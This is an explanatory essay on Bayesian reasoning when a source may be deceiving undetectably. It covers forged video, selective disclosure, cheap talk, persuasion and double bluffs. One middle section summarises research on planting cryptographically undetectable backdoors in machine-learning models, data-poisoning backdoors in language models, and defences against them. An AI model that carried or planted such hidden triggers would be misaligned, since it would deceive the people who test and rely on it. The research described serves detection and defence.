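# How to reason when a capable agent may be deceiving you undetectably

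## Deceivers, evidence and what "undetectable" means

Reasoning under possible deception means forming beliefs from evidence that another agent may have manufactured, altered or selected to mislead. Philosophers have long discussed this as a problem about whether we can trust our senses. Statisticians and cryptographers study a version of it when they ask whether any test can tell two sources of data apart. Intelligence analysts and people who test AI systems face it in their work.

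Suppose a video shows a lorry leaving a warehouse at night, and a viewer accepts that it may be the work of a forger who can make fake recordings that no inspection of the file would expose. The forger would be a deceiver, meaning an agent that shapes what someone observes in order to give them false beliefs or steer their choices. A forgery would look the same as a real recording, but that doesn't by itself make the video worthless as evidence. Whether the viewer should still believe the lorry left because of the video depends on how much of their evidence the deceiver controls and on what "undetectable" means. People use the word for at least four different things.

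### Local and total deception

The deception in this case is local, because the forger controls only one source. The viewer can still question the driver, count the stock or look for tyre marks, none of which has to depend on the forger. In total deception, one deceiver produces everything the victim experiences, so any check the victim makes yields only more of the deceiver's output.

The classic description of total deception is in Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes was looking for something he could not doubt, and he raised his doubts in stages. The senses sometimes mislead about small or distant things. Dreams can reproduce a whole scene, such as sitting by the fire in a dressing gown, and he found "no certain marks" that separate waking from sleep. An all-powerful God could have made him perceive earth and sky where none exist, and even go wrong each time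 he added two and three. Finally, he supposed that a "malignant demon", as powerful as it is deceitful, feeds him illusions, so that he falsely believes he has hands, eyes and a body. He did not claim the demon was likely, and in the same meditation he called his old opinions "highly probable" and more reasonable to believe than to deny. He said he could allow himself so much distrust because "the end I now seek is not action but knowledge".

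The brain-in-a-vat scenario, which Gilbert Harman conceived and Hilary Putnam developed, is a twentieth-century version of the demon scenario. A scientist removes a brain from its body, keeps it alive in a vat and connects its nerves to a computer that sends the impulses a body would have sent. Philosophers call this type of claim a skeptical hypothesis, meaning that our experience is just as it is but most of our beliefs about the world are false.

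Barry Stroud's case of a man who wakes in a locked room full of television screens falls between the forged video and the vat. The man can check whether the screens agree with one another, but he cannot compare any of them with the world outside. Harris discusses the case alongside Descartes's demon in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*. Harris argues that people who worry about fabricated video are better placed than this man, because they can check some footage by other means and can ask who published it. But they seldom have time to check much, so in practice the position of someone watching the warehouse video may be closer to the man's than the word "local" suggests.

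Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, denies that the victim of a deceiving demon would have the same evidence as everyone else. He counts the fact that there are no demons as part of his own evidence, and a victim could not have that evidence because in the victim's case it would be false. This dispute about "evidence" doesn't affect the calculations as long as "observation" means only what appears to the agent, on a screen or in experience, since that can be the same whether or not the agent is deceived.

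### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Three numbers fix how far a video should move a belief. The prior is the probability that the viewer gives to the event before seeing the footage, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects them: it is how many times more probable the footage is if the event happened than if it did not. With odds in place of probabilities (a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9), Bayes's rule is a single multiplication:

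posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An honest camera, meaning one with no deceiver between the lens and the viewer, can still make mistakes. Suppose that when a lorry leaves, the footage shows it with probability 0.90, because fog or a bad angle sometimes hides it. When no lorry leaves, the footage still seems to show one leaving with probability 0.01, perhaps because of a passing van. The likelihood ratio for footage of a departure is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. A viewer who sees such footage, and whose prior that a lorry left was 10%, multiplies odds of 1 to 9 by 90 and gets 10 to 1, a posterior of about 91%.

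Counting nights gives the same result. Out of 1,000 nights, a lorry leaves on 100, and the camera shows it on 90 of them. On the other 900 nights, the camera shows a lorry 9 times. So a lorry appears on the screen on 99 nights, and it is real on 90 of them. An empty screen is also evidence. Its ratio is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, which lowers the viewer's probability that a lorry left from 10% to about 1%.

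How lifelike the picture looks matters only through its effect on these two probabilities. A sharp image of a lorry is strong evidence because such images seldom turn up on nights without lorries, and a forger can change that. Fallis (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. *Real Fakes*, a paper on online misinformation, explains his reasoning with an example about snakes. The bands of a venomous coral snake are a less reliable sign of venom where harmless king snakes have similar bands, because the sign's value depends on how probable the bands are on a venomous snake compared with a harmless one. A forger raises the 0.01 by inventing departures, and can also lower the 0.90 by hiding real ones.

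How much damage this does depends on the deception rate e, which is the probability, before anyone looks at the footage, that a deceiver runs this particular source. The forger's skill alone does not determine e, since even a perfect forger leaves e close to zero if he has no interest in warehouses. *Real Fakes* contrasts two accounts of when fakes threaten knowledge. One requires that convincing and relevant fakes actually exist in the viewer's surroundings, while the other requires only that somebody could easily make them. For a viewer who reasons with probabilities, both facts bear on how high to set e, as do motive and opportunity.

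Losing knowledge is also different from losing evidence. Some philosophers require that knowledge be "safe", which means roughly that the believer could not easily have been wrong. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* describes a situation in which nearly everything people believe from online video is true, yet they could easily have watched one sophisticated fake, and concludes that this one fake makes their beliefs unsafe. Even if that is right, the viewer's posterior may have fallen by only a percentage point or two, and the posterior is more useful for deciding what to do about the warehouse than whether the viewer's belief counts as knowledge.

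### Four grades of "undetectable"

How well a deceiver hides is separate from how much it controls. A forger who controls only a single camera could hide the forgery flawlessly, and so be harder to detect than a careless demon who controls far more.

Deception is exactly undetectable when every observation is as probable as it would be from an honest source. The likelihood ratio between "deceiver" and "honest" is then 1 for anything the viewer might see, so the odds that the source is honest never change, however long the viewer watches. For example, the honest camera shows a lorry on 99 nights in 1,000. A forger who takes over the feed and ignores the warehouse can match it exactly by showing a lorry with probability 0.099 each night, provided that the viewer has only the footage to go on. Philosophers stipulate exact undetectability for the demon and the vat. It is hard for a human forger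 to achieve, since the forger has to know how often lorries really leave and how often the camera errs.

Suppose the forger guesses slightly wrong and shows a lorry on 12% of nights. The deception is now nearly undetectable, and statisticians measure how nearly by the total variation distance: the largest gap, over all sets of possible observations, between the probability that the honest source gives to the set and the probability that the deceiver gives to it. For sources with finitely many possible outputs it equals half the sum of the differences,

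d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

and runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources whose outputs never overlap. Here it is 0.12 − 0.099 = 0.021. The distance sets a limit on every test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. By a standard lemma, which *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) restates, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test on a single observation add up to at least 1 − d. A lazy test that always answers "honest" has a sum of exactly 1, so with d = 0.021 the best conceivable test barely improves on it. If honest and forged feeds are equally common, it guesses right about 51% of the time.

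Near-exact undetectability protects a deceiver who acts once much better than one who has to keep deceiving, because a forgery becomes easier to detect over many nights. If the nights are independent and the same forger runs the feed throughout, a viewer who counts lorries can tell a 12% feed from a 9.9% feed about 86% of the time after 1,000 nights, and about 99% of the time after 5,000. The distance for one night does not alone determine how many nights a test needs. Suppose a forger gets the frequencies right but leaves, in one clip out of a hundred, a shadow that never occurs in genuine footage. The one-night distance is only 0.01, but a single such shadow proves the feed is forged, and the chance of seeing at least one in 500 clips is above 99%. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a formula, accurate up to constant factors, for the distance between whole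 runs of independent observations.

A source can also be far from honest in total variation and still escape detection, because no one could carry out the test that would expose it. For example, a generator might stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million random-looking bits. It can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible million-bit strings, so its distance from true randomness is almost exactly 1. Anyone who could try all the keys would notice, but nobody can try 2^256 keys. Cryptographers therefore consider only feasible tests. Two families of sources, indexed by a size n such as the key length, are computationally indistinguishable if every test that runs in time polynomial in n outputs "yes" with nearly the same probability on both. The gap between the two probabilities must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n.

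*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that a tester cannot feasibly detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's verdict by slightly altering an application, for instance in the last digits of the amount. One construction uses digital signatures and works for any model. A tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered model differs from the original. The other construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the complete model and its training data, but it covers only particular training methods (random Fourier features and a simple type of neural network). There, the firm follows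 the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as most cryptography does.

How a backdoor enters a model affects whether it can have cryptographic protection. Many enter through poisoned data, training examples that an attacker has deliberately mislabelled. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the labels are the only route, the rule that triggers the backdoor cannot have this protection. Training the model on the poisoned data is a way of learning the rule from examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models, a rule based on a learnable secret became recoverable as it became effective, while a cryptographically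 hard rule never became effective. The proof is about reconstructing the trigger from examples of it, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover the tampered random numbers described by Goldwasser and colleagues.

When people call a fake undetectable, they usually mean something weaker still, practical undetectability, which means that a particular observer can't detect the fake with present tools. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of deepfake research, reports a finding that people separated deepfakes from real videos no better than chance and overestimated their ability to do so. The finding is about viewers, and a specialist with the original file might do far better. *Real Fakes* gives the example of a king snake, which fools a novice but not a snake expert.

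An observer may notice a deception without being able to explain it. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study artificial agents that reason about one another to a limited depth. The agent that reasons less deeply cannot correctly infer the other's intentions, so they gave it a way to check whether its opponent behaves as it expects, and a defensive strategy for when the opponent does not. This made it less exploitable by the deeper agent in two kinds of repeated game.

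Exact undetectability implies the three weaker grades, but none of them implies it. An argument that assumes no observation could ever bear on a source's honesty requires exact undetectability, while the evidence about real forgeries usually supports only the practical grade. A viewer who cannot judge the warehouse video today therefore has reason to keep the file, because next year's test may work on it. If the forgery were exactly undetectable, no later test of the same footage could expose it.

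### Telling whether a source is honest, and learning from it

All four grades concern whether a source is honest, but the viewer wanted to know whether the lorry left. A source's honesty doesn't determine how much the viewer can learn from it. A camera with its lens cap on gives no false information, but it shows nothing. A liar who always states the opposite of the truth is an excellent informant for anyone who has noticed the habit.

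The same holds when the deception is exactly undetectable. A deception policy is a deceiver's rule for deciding what to show, given what is true. Several policies put a lorry on the screen on 99 nights in 1,000. The forger who ignores the warehouse shows one with probability 0.099 whether or not a lorry left. The likelihood ratio for the departure is 1, so a viewer who knew that this forger ran the feed would still put the chance of a departure at 10%. Another forger might suppress every real departure and invent one on 11% of the quiet nights, which also comes to 99 nights in 1,000. A viewer who knew that policy and saw a lorry on the screen would conclude that none had left. A forger waiting to deceive later might pass on the genuine footage unaltered, and a viewer who knew this and saw a lorry would put the chance of a departure at 91%. Nobody could tell any of these feeds from the honest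 one by the footage alone.

Outside information limits which policies a forger can use without being detected. If the viewer later learns from the warehouse's books which nights lorries left, a few departures are enough to expose the forgers who ignored or inverted the truth. To stay exactly undetectable to a viewer with such records, a forger has to show a departure on 90% of the nights when a lorry left and on only 1% of the other nights. While the forger does this, the footage is as informative as an honest camera's.

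People can sometimes get correct answers from software without knowing whether it is sound. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor that no feasible test would find. Its simplest example is a program for addition and subtraction that gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number r, asks the program for x + r and y − r, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three requests fails about 15% of the time, so at most about 45% of runs go wrong. The majority answer over many runs is therefore almost certainly right, even though the user never learns which inputs produce wrong answers. For machine-learning models, the method requires no trust in the model, but it does require an assumption about the correct labels, for example that they lie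 close to a linear function of the inputs.

The viewer of the warehouse video is usually in a similar position, not knowing whether the footage came from the honest camera or from the forger who ignores what happens at the warehouse. Both show a lorry on 9.9% of nights, so seeing one doesn't change the odds that the footage is genuine. It still raises the probability that a lorry left, because an honest camera may have recorded it. The size of the increase depends on the deception rate.

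## Working out what a deceiver would do

The warehouse calculations worked because they specified a forger, someone who controls one camera and pays no attention to the lorries. Suppose the viewer knows less than that and thinks only "this footage may be deceptive". Bayes's rule now needs a number that the viewer doesn't have: the probability that a deceiver would have shown this footage and not something else. "I may be deceived" is compatible with a lorry on the screen, an empty yard or no picture at all, so it predicts none of them. (The broad version of the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis has the same gap, which narrower versions fill by saying what experiences the scientist supplies.)

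To get the number, the viewer has to specify what the deceiver wants and can do, and what policy would follow from that. A thief who has emptied the warehouse wants the night to look quiet, while an owner planning a false insurance claim wants a robbery on film. The thief may know how to freeze the picture but not how to fake convincing footage of a lorry. If several policies remain plausible, the viewer averages their predictions, weighted by the probability of each policy.

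### Sources that lie, repeat themselves or guess

A dealer is selling a closed box. A buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that it holds a diamond and asks the dealer whether it does. The dealer says yes. The buyer's new estimate should depend on the dealer's policy for answering.

| How the dealer answers | Chance of "yes" if there is a diamond | Chance of "yes" if the box is empty | Buyer's probability of a diamond after "yes" |
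|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthfully | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Always falsely | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| "Yes", whatever the truth | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| By tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Always truthfully (80% likely) or always falsely (20% likely) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |

Consistent lying is a poor choice for a deceiver whose victim has had time to study it, because a known liar is a good informant. The buyer learns nothing about the box from a dealer who always says "yes" or from one who tosses a coin. Repeated questions would tell these two dealers apart, since the coin tosser would soon contradict himself, but the buyer would still know nothing new about the box.

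In the last row the buyer doesn't know which of two dealers he is facing. If he thinks them equally likely, a "yes" leaves him at 30%, even though either dealer's answer would settle the matter if he knew which dealer gave it. He might find out by asking a question whose answer he already knows. But this works only if the dealer follows the same rule for every question, and a sensible deceiver tells the truth whenever the buyer can check.

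### Telling only the truth

A deceiver can also mislead without saying anything false. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, an index of posts on the subject, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" selling a box that may contain a diamond. By law, the arguer can make only true statements, but he doesn't have to say everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are in fact more likely to have one.

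What the buyer should conclude depends on how the dealer chooses which features to mention. As an invented example, suppose a box has ten features, and each is favourable with probability 0.6 if there is a diamond and 0.4 if there isn't, independently of the others. One favourable feature then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The dealer truthfully mentions three favourable ones. If he picked three features blindly and reported whatever he found, the combined ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the buyer's probability of a diamond rises from 30% to 59%. If he names three favourable features whenever there are at least three, he could do so for 99% of the boxes with diamonds and 83% of the empty ones, so the probability should rise only to 34%. If he mentions every favourable feature, the other seven must be unfavourable, and the probability falls to 8%.

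The fall to 8% means that a true argument for a claim can be good evidence against it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that* reaches the same conclusion with a model in which arguments are random draws from a normal distribution and someone censors some of them. It suggests this may defend people who become more confident after hearing a case against their view. If they expected the best arguments available and heard weak ones, they may have updated correctly.

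The Monty Hall problem is the best-known puzzle about selected truths. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, with goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, recommend asking how likely the host was to do this under each hypothesis, which depends on his rule for choosing a door. Most people instead assume that the two closed doors are now equally likely. Rosenthal (2005), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, shows how the chance of winning by switching changes with the rule. In the table, "this" means that the host opens door 3, reveals a goat and offers the switch.

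| Host's rule | Chance of this if the car is behind door 1 | Chance of this if it is behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random if he has two to choose from | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or door 3 at random and might have revealed the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, and opens door 2 whenever he can | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always reveals a goat, opening door 3 with probability p if he has a choice | p | 1 | 1/(1 + p) |
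| Reveals a goat and offers a switch only if the first pick was right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The contestant sees the same goat behind the same door in every row. Small differences in wording can change which row applies. In Rosenthal's version of the second rule, the host slips on a banana peel and knocks open a door that happens not to hide the car. Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, objects that this wording makes the puzzle logically equivalent to the original, and that it needs restating before the answer becomes one half. Fallis and Lewis avoid this problem by stating that their random host might have revealed the car.

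A contestant who doesn't know the host's rule can still work out whether to switch. Suppose the host is either the standard one or the hostile one in the last row, who offers a switch only to contestants who would lose by switching. The standard host always makes an offer and the hostile host makes one a third of the time, so an offer is some evidence that the host is standard. Switching is the better choice as long as the contestant's prior for the hostile host is below one half, so the mere possibility of trickery isn't enough to change the decision.

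Selective disclosure is least harmful when the audience knows what the speaker could have shown. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom as the origin of the study of speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a car seller holds a certificate grading the car from 1 to 10, and the buyer knows he has it. A seller with a 10 shows it. The buyer can therefore infer that a silent seller has a 9 or less, so a seller with a 9 shows it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until the buyer can infer that a silent seller has a 1. The buyer learns the grade even though most sellers would have liked to hide it.

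This reasoning fails if the buyer can't tell whether the seller has a certificate. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) describes a plaintiff who wants high damages when the true damage is medium. Plaintiffs obtain a certain document in 60% of medium cases and 40% of high cases. The document is genuine and rules out low damages, but it fits both medium and high. If she holds it back in a third of the cases where she has it, she presents it 40% of the time, just as an honest plaintiff with a high claim would. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception, and they prove that no court procedure would separate the two kinds of case whatever the litigants' preferences.

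The deception is also fragile. Suppose a plaintiff occasionally obtains a second document that exists only when damages are high. A plaintiff with a medium claim can never produce it. Its absence from one case proves nothing, but she can no longer match the pattern of evidence from honest plaintiffs, and Banerjee and Chen construct a system of bets among the litigants that exploits the mismatch.

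Selective reporting can do harm even when the speaker isn't hostile. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) studies a sender who wants both to inform and to persuade the receiver. It finds that even a small wish to persuade can make the message much less informative if the sender can't commit to a rule for choosing what to send.

### Talk that costs nothing

Many messages come with no document to check. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what a rational listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more and wants something slightly different.

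Suppose a repair needs anywhere from 0 to 100 days of work, with every length equally likely, and only the mechanic knows the length. The owner wants to pay for exactly that many days, the mechanic wants to be paid for 10 more, and each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the days paid for and the days they want. The owner can't rely on an exact report. If the owner believed it, the mechanic would add 10 days, and if the owner subtracted 10, the mechanic would add 20. But the mechanic can credibly say whether the job is "small", under 30 days, or "large", over 30. The owner then pays for the average length in that group, which is 15 days or 65. A mechanic with a 30-day job wants to be paid for 40 days, halfway between 15 and 65, so either answer suits him equally. He prefers to say "small" if the job is shorter and "large" if it is longer, so he has no reason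 to lie.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in every equilibrium reveals only which interval the truth lies in. An equilibrium here is a speaker's policy and a listener's policy such that neither party would gain by changing only their own. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in part of the proof, and the theorem stands.

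More closely aligned interests allow finer intervals. If the mechanic wants only one extra day, up to seven categories are possible, and if he wants 25 or more, no message carries any information. The listener can therefore use the size of the conflict to estimate how much to believe, without catching the speaker in a lie. But there is also always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message, because a speaker who expects to be ignored has no reason to make his messages informative. The result that the listener does better when preferences are more similar assumes that the two coordinate on the most informative equilibrium, as Crawford and Sobel make clear.

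### Persuading someone who knows the policy

A speaker who can commit to a policy in advance can do much better than the mechanic. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He chooses how to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

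The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60, half of whom are innocent.

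She makes no error of reasoning. Her beliefs average to her prior of 30%, since she ends at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the rest. But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases, and she is still right in 70, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones.

The averaging rule also limits how often the prosecutor can win. If the judge demanded 90% confidence, no investigation could produce convictions in more than a third of cases, because 0.3 / 0.9 is one third. More generally, if a listener knows the policy and initially gives a claim probability p, no policy can raise her confidence to c or higher more than p/c of the time. A deceiver can exceed that limit only if the listener has the wrong prior, misjudges the policy or updates badly.

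Kamenica and Gentzkow found that, unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, bringing preferences closer together can reduce communication. The models differ because the prosecutor commits in advance to how he will report, whereas the mechanic chooses his words after seeing the job. If the prosecutor could rewrite the report afterwards, he would always write "guilty", and the judge would ignore him.

*Credible Persuasion* (2022) examines a weaker form of commitment, in which the audience can observe how often the sender sends each message but not whether he attaches it to the right cases. He could secretly swap the labels on good and bad items while keeping the totals the same, much as the forger in the warehouse matched the nightly frequency of lorries. A sender who gains more from passing off a bad item than from placing a good one is tempted to do this. In the paper's used-car example, this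 temptation ends all useful communication. In its example of a school describing students to an employer, which has the same 30% prior, the school loses nothing under this weaker commitment.

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the sender can run experiments and hide the results he dislikes. He can still do as well as the committed prosecutor if he can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some response that the sender never prefers to the outcomes he was hoping for. In the courtroom that response is acquittal, and a judge who acquits whenever the prosecutor fails to produce the expected report gives him a reason to produce it.

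### Reports that someone manipulates only sometimes

Most real sources fall somewhere between being bound by a promise and being free to make things up. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a source that follows its announced policy with some probability and otherwise says whatever the person controlling it wants. In the paper's example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and she asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2 units) if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75%, a small one (1 unit) if it thinks the chance is between 25% and 75%, and none if it thinks the chance is below 25%. The firm knows how the bank is supposed to prepare the report, but it can't tell whether she has interfered.

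If she never interferes, her best plan is a deliberately inaccurate report that gives the right verdict three times out of four. The firm puts the probability that the truth is "good" at exactly 75% after a "good" verdict and 25% after a "bad" one. It invests 1.5 units on average, and its expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report.

Now suppose she interferes with probability 1/3, and has the bank announce a good economy whenever she does. The blurred report would no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment, so she commissions a completely accurate one. The firm hears "good" in every good economy and in a third of the bad ones, so after "good" it again puts the probability of a good economy at 75%. It invests 2 units after "good" and nothing after "bad". Average investment falls to about 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. The possibility of interference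 forced the leader to provide better information, which Lipnowski and colleagues call productive mistrust.

If the deception rate is even slightly above one third, a completely accurate official report can't make the firm 75% confident. The leader then does best by telling the firm nothing and accepting the small investment, so investment drops abruptly from 1.33 to 1 and the firm's profit returns to 0.25. A rate of up to a quarter doesn't hurt the leader, because she can make the official report just accurate enough to offset her own interference.

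The leader adjusts the official report to the suspicion she expects, so more suspicion can make the source more informative up to a point and then useless. A viewer who simply discounts the source by the deception rate, as if the leader's reporting were fixed, would miss this. The example assumes that the firm knows the deception rate and the announced policy, and that the two sides settle on the equilibrium the leader likes best. A firm that had to guess the rate might do much worse.

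### Double bluff

If the deceiver and the victim each adjust to the other, it isn't obvious where the reasoning should stop. An essay on ambiguous evidence in Phenomenal World describes someone who tosses a coin, looks at it and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." The remark could be a clue that the coin landed heads. The grin could mean that the remark is a trick and the answer is tails. Or the speaker could expect the listener to think of that, and the answer is heads. Each extra step reverses the conclusion, so a listener who considers an odd number of steps as likely as an even number should stay 50% confident in heads.

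A double bluff shows the truth to someone who is likely to take it for a trick. The clever arguer could give a weak argument for a box that does contain a diamond, and a buyer who has learned to distrust weak arguments would turn the box down. The Allies did something similar in 1944. They had placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an invasion at Calais. According to a Diplomatic Courier review of *Double Cross*, a history of the D-Day spies, the plan also aimed to make the real landing in Normandy look like a diversion. After the landing had begun, Hitler refused to release troops from the Calais area.

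In game theory, the regress ends at a pair of policies that neither side would want to change even after learning the other's. In a simplified version of the invasion, with invented values, an attack on undefended Calais is worth 2 to the attacker, an attack on undefended Normandy is worth 1, and an attack on a defended place is worth nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender guards Calais with probability 2/3, both attacks are worth 2/3 on average. If the attacker chooses Normandy with probability 2/3, the defender's expected loss is also 2/3 wherever he puts his troops. Neither can therefore gain by thinking one step further. The defender should give no weight to rumours that the attacker could have spread without giving anything up.

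In this equilibrium the attacker finds Normandy undefended four times in nine, but only by luck, since nobody has believed a lie. This doesn't describe 1944 well, when the Germans did believe one. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2001) calls lying to enemies "hard to explain using standard game-theoretic methods", because those methods assume that everyone's expectations are correct. His model includes some players who reason imperfectly, so rational players must allow for the chance of meeting one. In some cases, rational players exploit the imperfect reasoners and nobody fools the rational ones. In others, rational players randomise, which protects everyone from exploitation, including the imperfect reasoners.

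A victim may not know how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking. Alon and colleagues explain why their artificial agents can't solve this by adding another level of reasoning. Each agent models only opponents who reason less deeply than it does. To model a deeper one, it would have to represent itself from that opponent's point of view, which leads to a paradox of self-reference. A deeper opponent can even exploit the agent's use of Bayes's rule by acting in ways that the agent's models explain wrongly. Alon and colleagues propose that the agent check whether the opponent behaves as expected, which it can do without working out the trick. They warn that this check can become too sensitive and flag opponents who aren't deceiving anyone.

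### How hard the calculation can be

The advice so far amounts to updating on the speaker's choice to say something, as well as on what was said. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that no computable reasoner can follow this rule in full generality. The difficulty arises even if the speaker is honest and follows a very simple program.

Demski claims that no program could calculate the beliefs of a listener who meets three conditions. She gives some probability to every speaker whose statements a computer program could list. She believes that the speaker is honest. Her beliefs are also minimally consistent, meaning that her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1. She doesn't have to notice all the logical consequences of what she believes.

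In the proof, a speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, by going through all possible proofs in order and stating each conclusion. After enough statements, the listener may be, say, 60% confident that the speaker is doing this. If so, everything the speaker says is true, and the speaker will eventually state every theorem. The listener must therefore already give a probability of at least 60% to every theorem, including those she hasn't heard, and, to be consistent, at most 40% to any statement whose negation is a theorem. A program that could calculate her probabilities to within five percentage points could then separate all provable statements from all refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if the axioms are consistent.

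In the discussion under the post, a critic argued that the listener's trouble comes from having to reason now about everything an endless process will ever produce, not from filtering, and that she can't have a perfect model of the speaker in any case. Demski replied that the ordinary Bayesian notion of belief doesn't allow for a consequence that a hypothesis implies but the believer hasn't yet worked out. He added that each of his assumptions is individually compatible with having a perfect model of the speaker among one's hypotheses. He conceded that the result was more a challenge to orthodox Bayesians than an advance in research, and that as research it would be better framed as a limit on how richly a certain kind of reasoner can learn.

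The critic seems right that the result depends on the endless recital. The buyer and the contestant each faced one question and a short list of policies, and their calculations took a few lines. A listener can also avoid Demski's conclusion by considering fewer kinds of speaker, or by leaving some statements without a probability. Either choice is risky when the speaker is a deceiver, who may be using a policy the listener left off her list.

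## How much one doubtful source still tells you

Suppose a lorry appears on the warehouse screen. The viewer gave a departure a 10% chance beforehand, and also thinks there is a 10% chance that a forger runs the feed (e = 0.1). The viewer doesn't have to settle whether the footage is genuine before learning from it. Either the source is honest or a deceiver runs it, so the posterior is an average of two beliefs. Call h the probability of a departure that the viewer would accept if the source were certainly honest, and q the probability if a deceiver were certainly running it. Then

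posterior = P(honest | footage) × h + P(deceiver | footage) × q

If the deception is exactly undetectable, the footage can't change the odds that the source is honest. The probability of a deceiver is still e after the viewer has seen the lorry, and the formula becomes

posterior = (1 − e) × h + e × q

For the honest camera, h is 91%. The honest possibility therefore contributes 0.9 × 0.91, or 82 percentage points, and the forger's policy affects only the rest. Every forger in the table shows a lorry on 9.9% of nights, as the honest camera does.

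| What the undetectable forger does | q | Viewer's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a lorry only on nights when none left | 0% | 82% |
| Ignores what happens at the warehouse | 10% | 83% |
| Passes on the genuine footage | 91% | 91% |
| Shows a lorry only on nights when one left | 100% | 92% |

Counting nights confirms the figure of 83%. Out of 10,000 nights, the honest camera covers 9,000 and shows a lorry on 891 of them, 810 of which are real departures. The forger who ignores the warehouse covers the other 1,000 and shows a lorry on 99, about 10 of which coincide by chance with a real departure. In total, a lorry appears on 990 nights, and one really left on about 820 of them.

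The viewer hardly needs to work out the deceiver's policy here, though doing so is usually essential. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the posterior cannot differ from h by more than e. Even a viewer with no idea which forger might be at work knows that the posterior is between 82% and 92%.

So a single source is still informative even when it might be deceiving you undetectably. The likelihood ratio for a departure was 90 with the honest camera, and it falls to 43 when there may be a forger who ignores the truth. An empty screen also keeps most of its value, reducing the probability of a departure to 2%, compared with about 1% for a camera that is certainly honest.

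The viewer may not know e exactly, but for one piece of footage only its average matters. Someone who thinks that e is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 should reason as if it were 0.1. (This shortcut fails for a series of clips from one source, because earlier clips may show which value is right.)

### Forgers who don't have to look honest

To remain exactly undetectable, a forger has to limit how often he lies, because his videos can't show lorries leaving more often than real ones would. A forger who sends one video and then disappears has less reason to be careful. Suppose he always sends a video of a departure, whether or not a lorry left.

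The viewer's posterior probability of a real departure is now only 48%. The forger shows a lorry on all 1,000 of its nights, and 100 of those have a real departure. The honest camera shows a lorry on another 891 nights. In total, a lorry appears on the screen on 1,891 nights, and 910 of those have a real departure.

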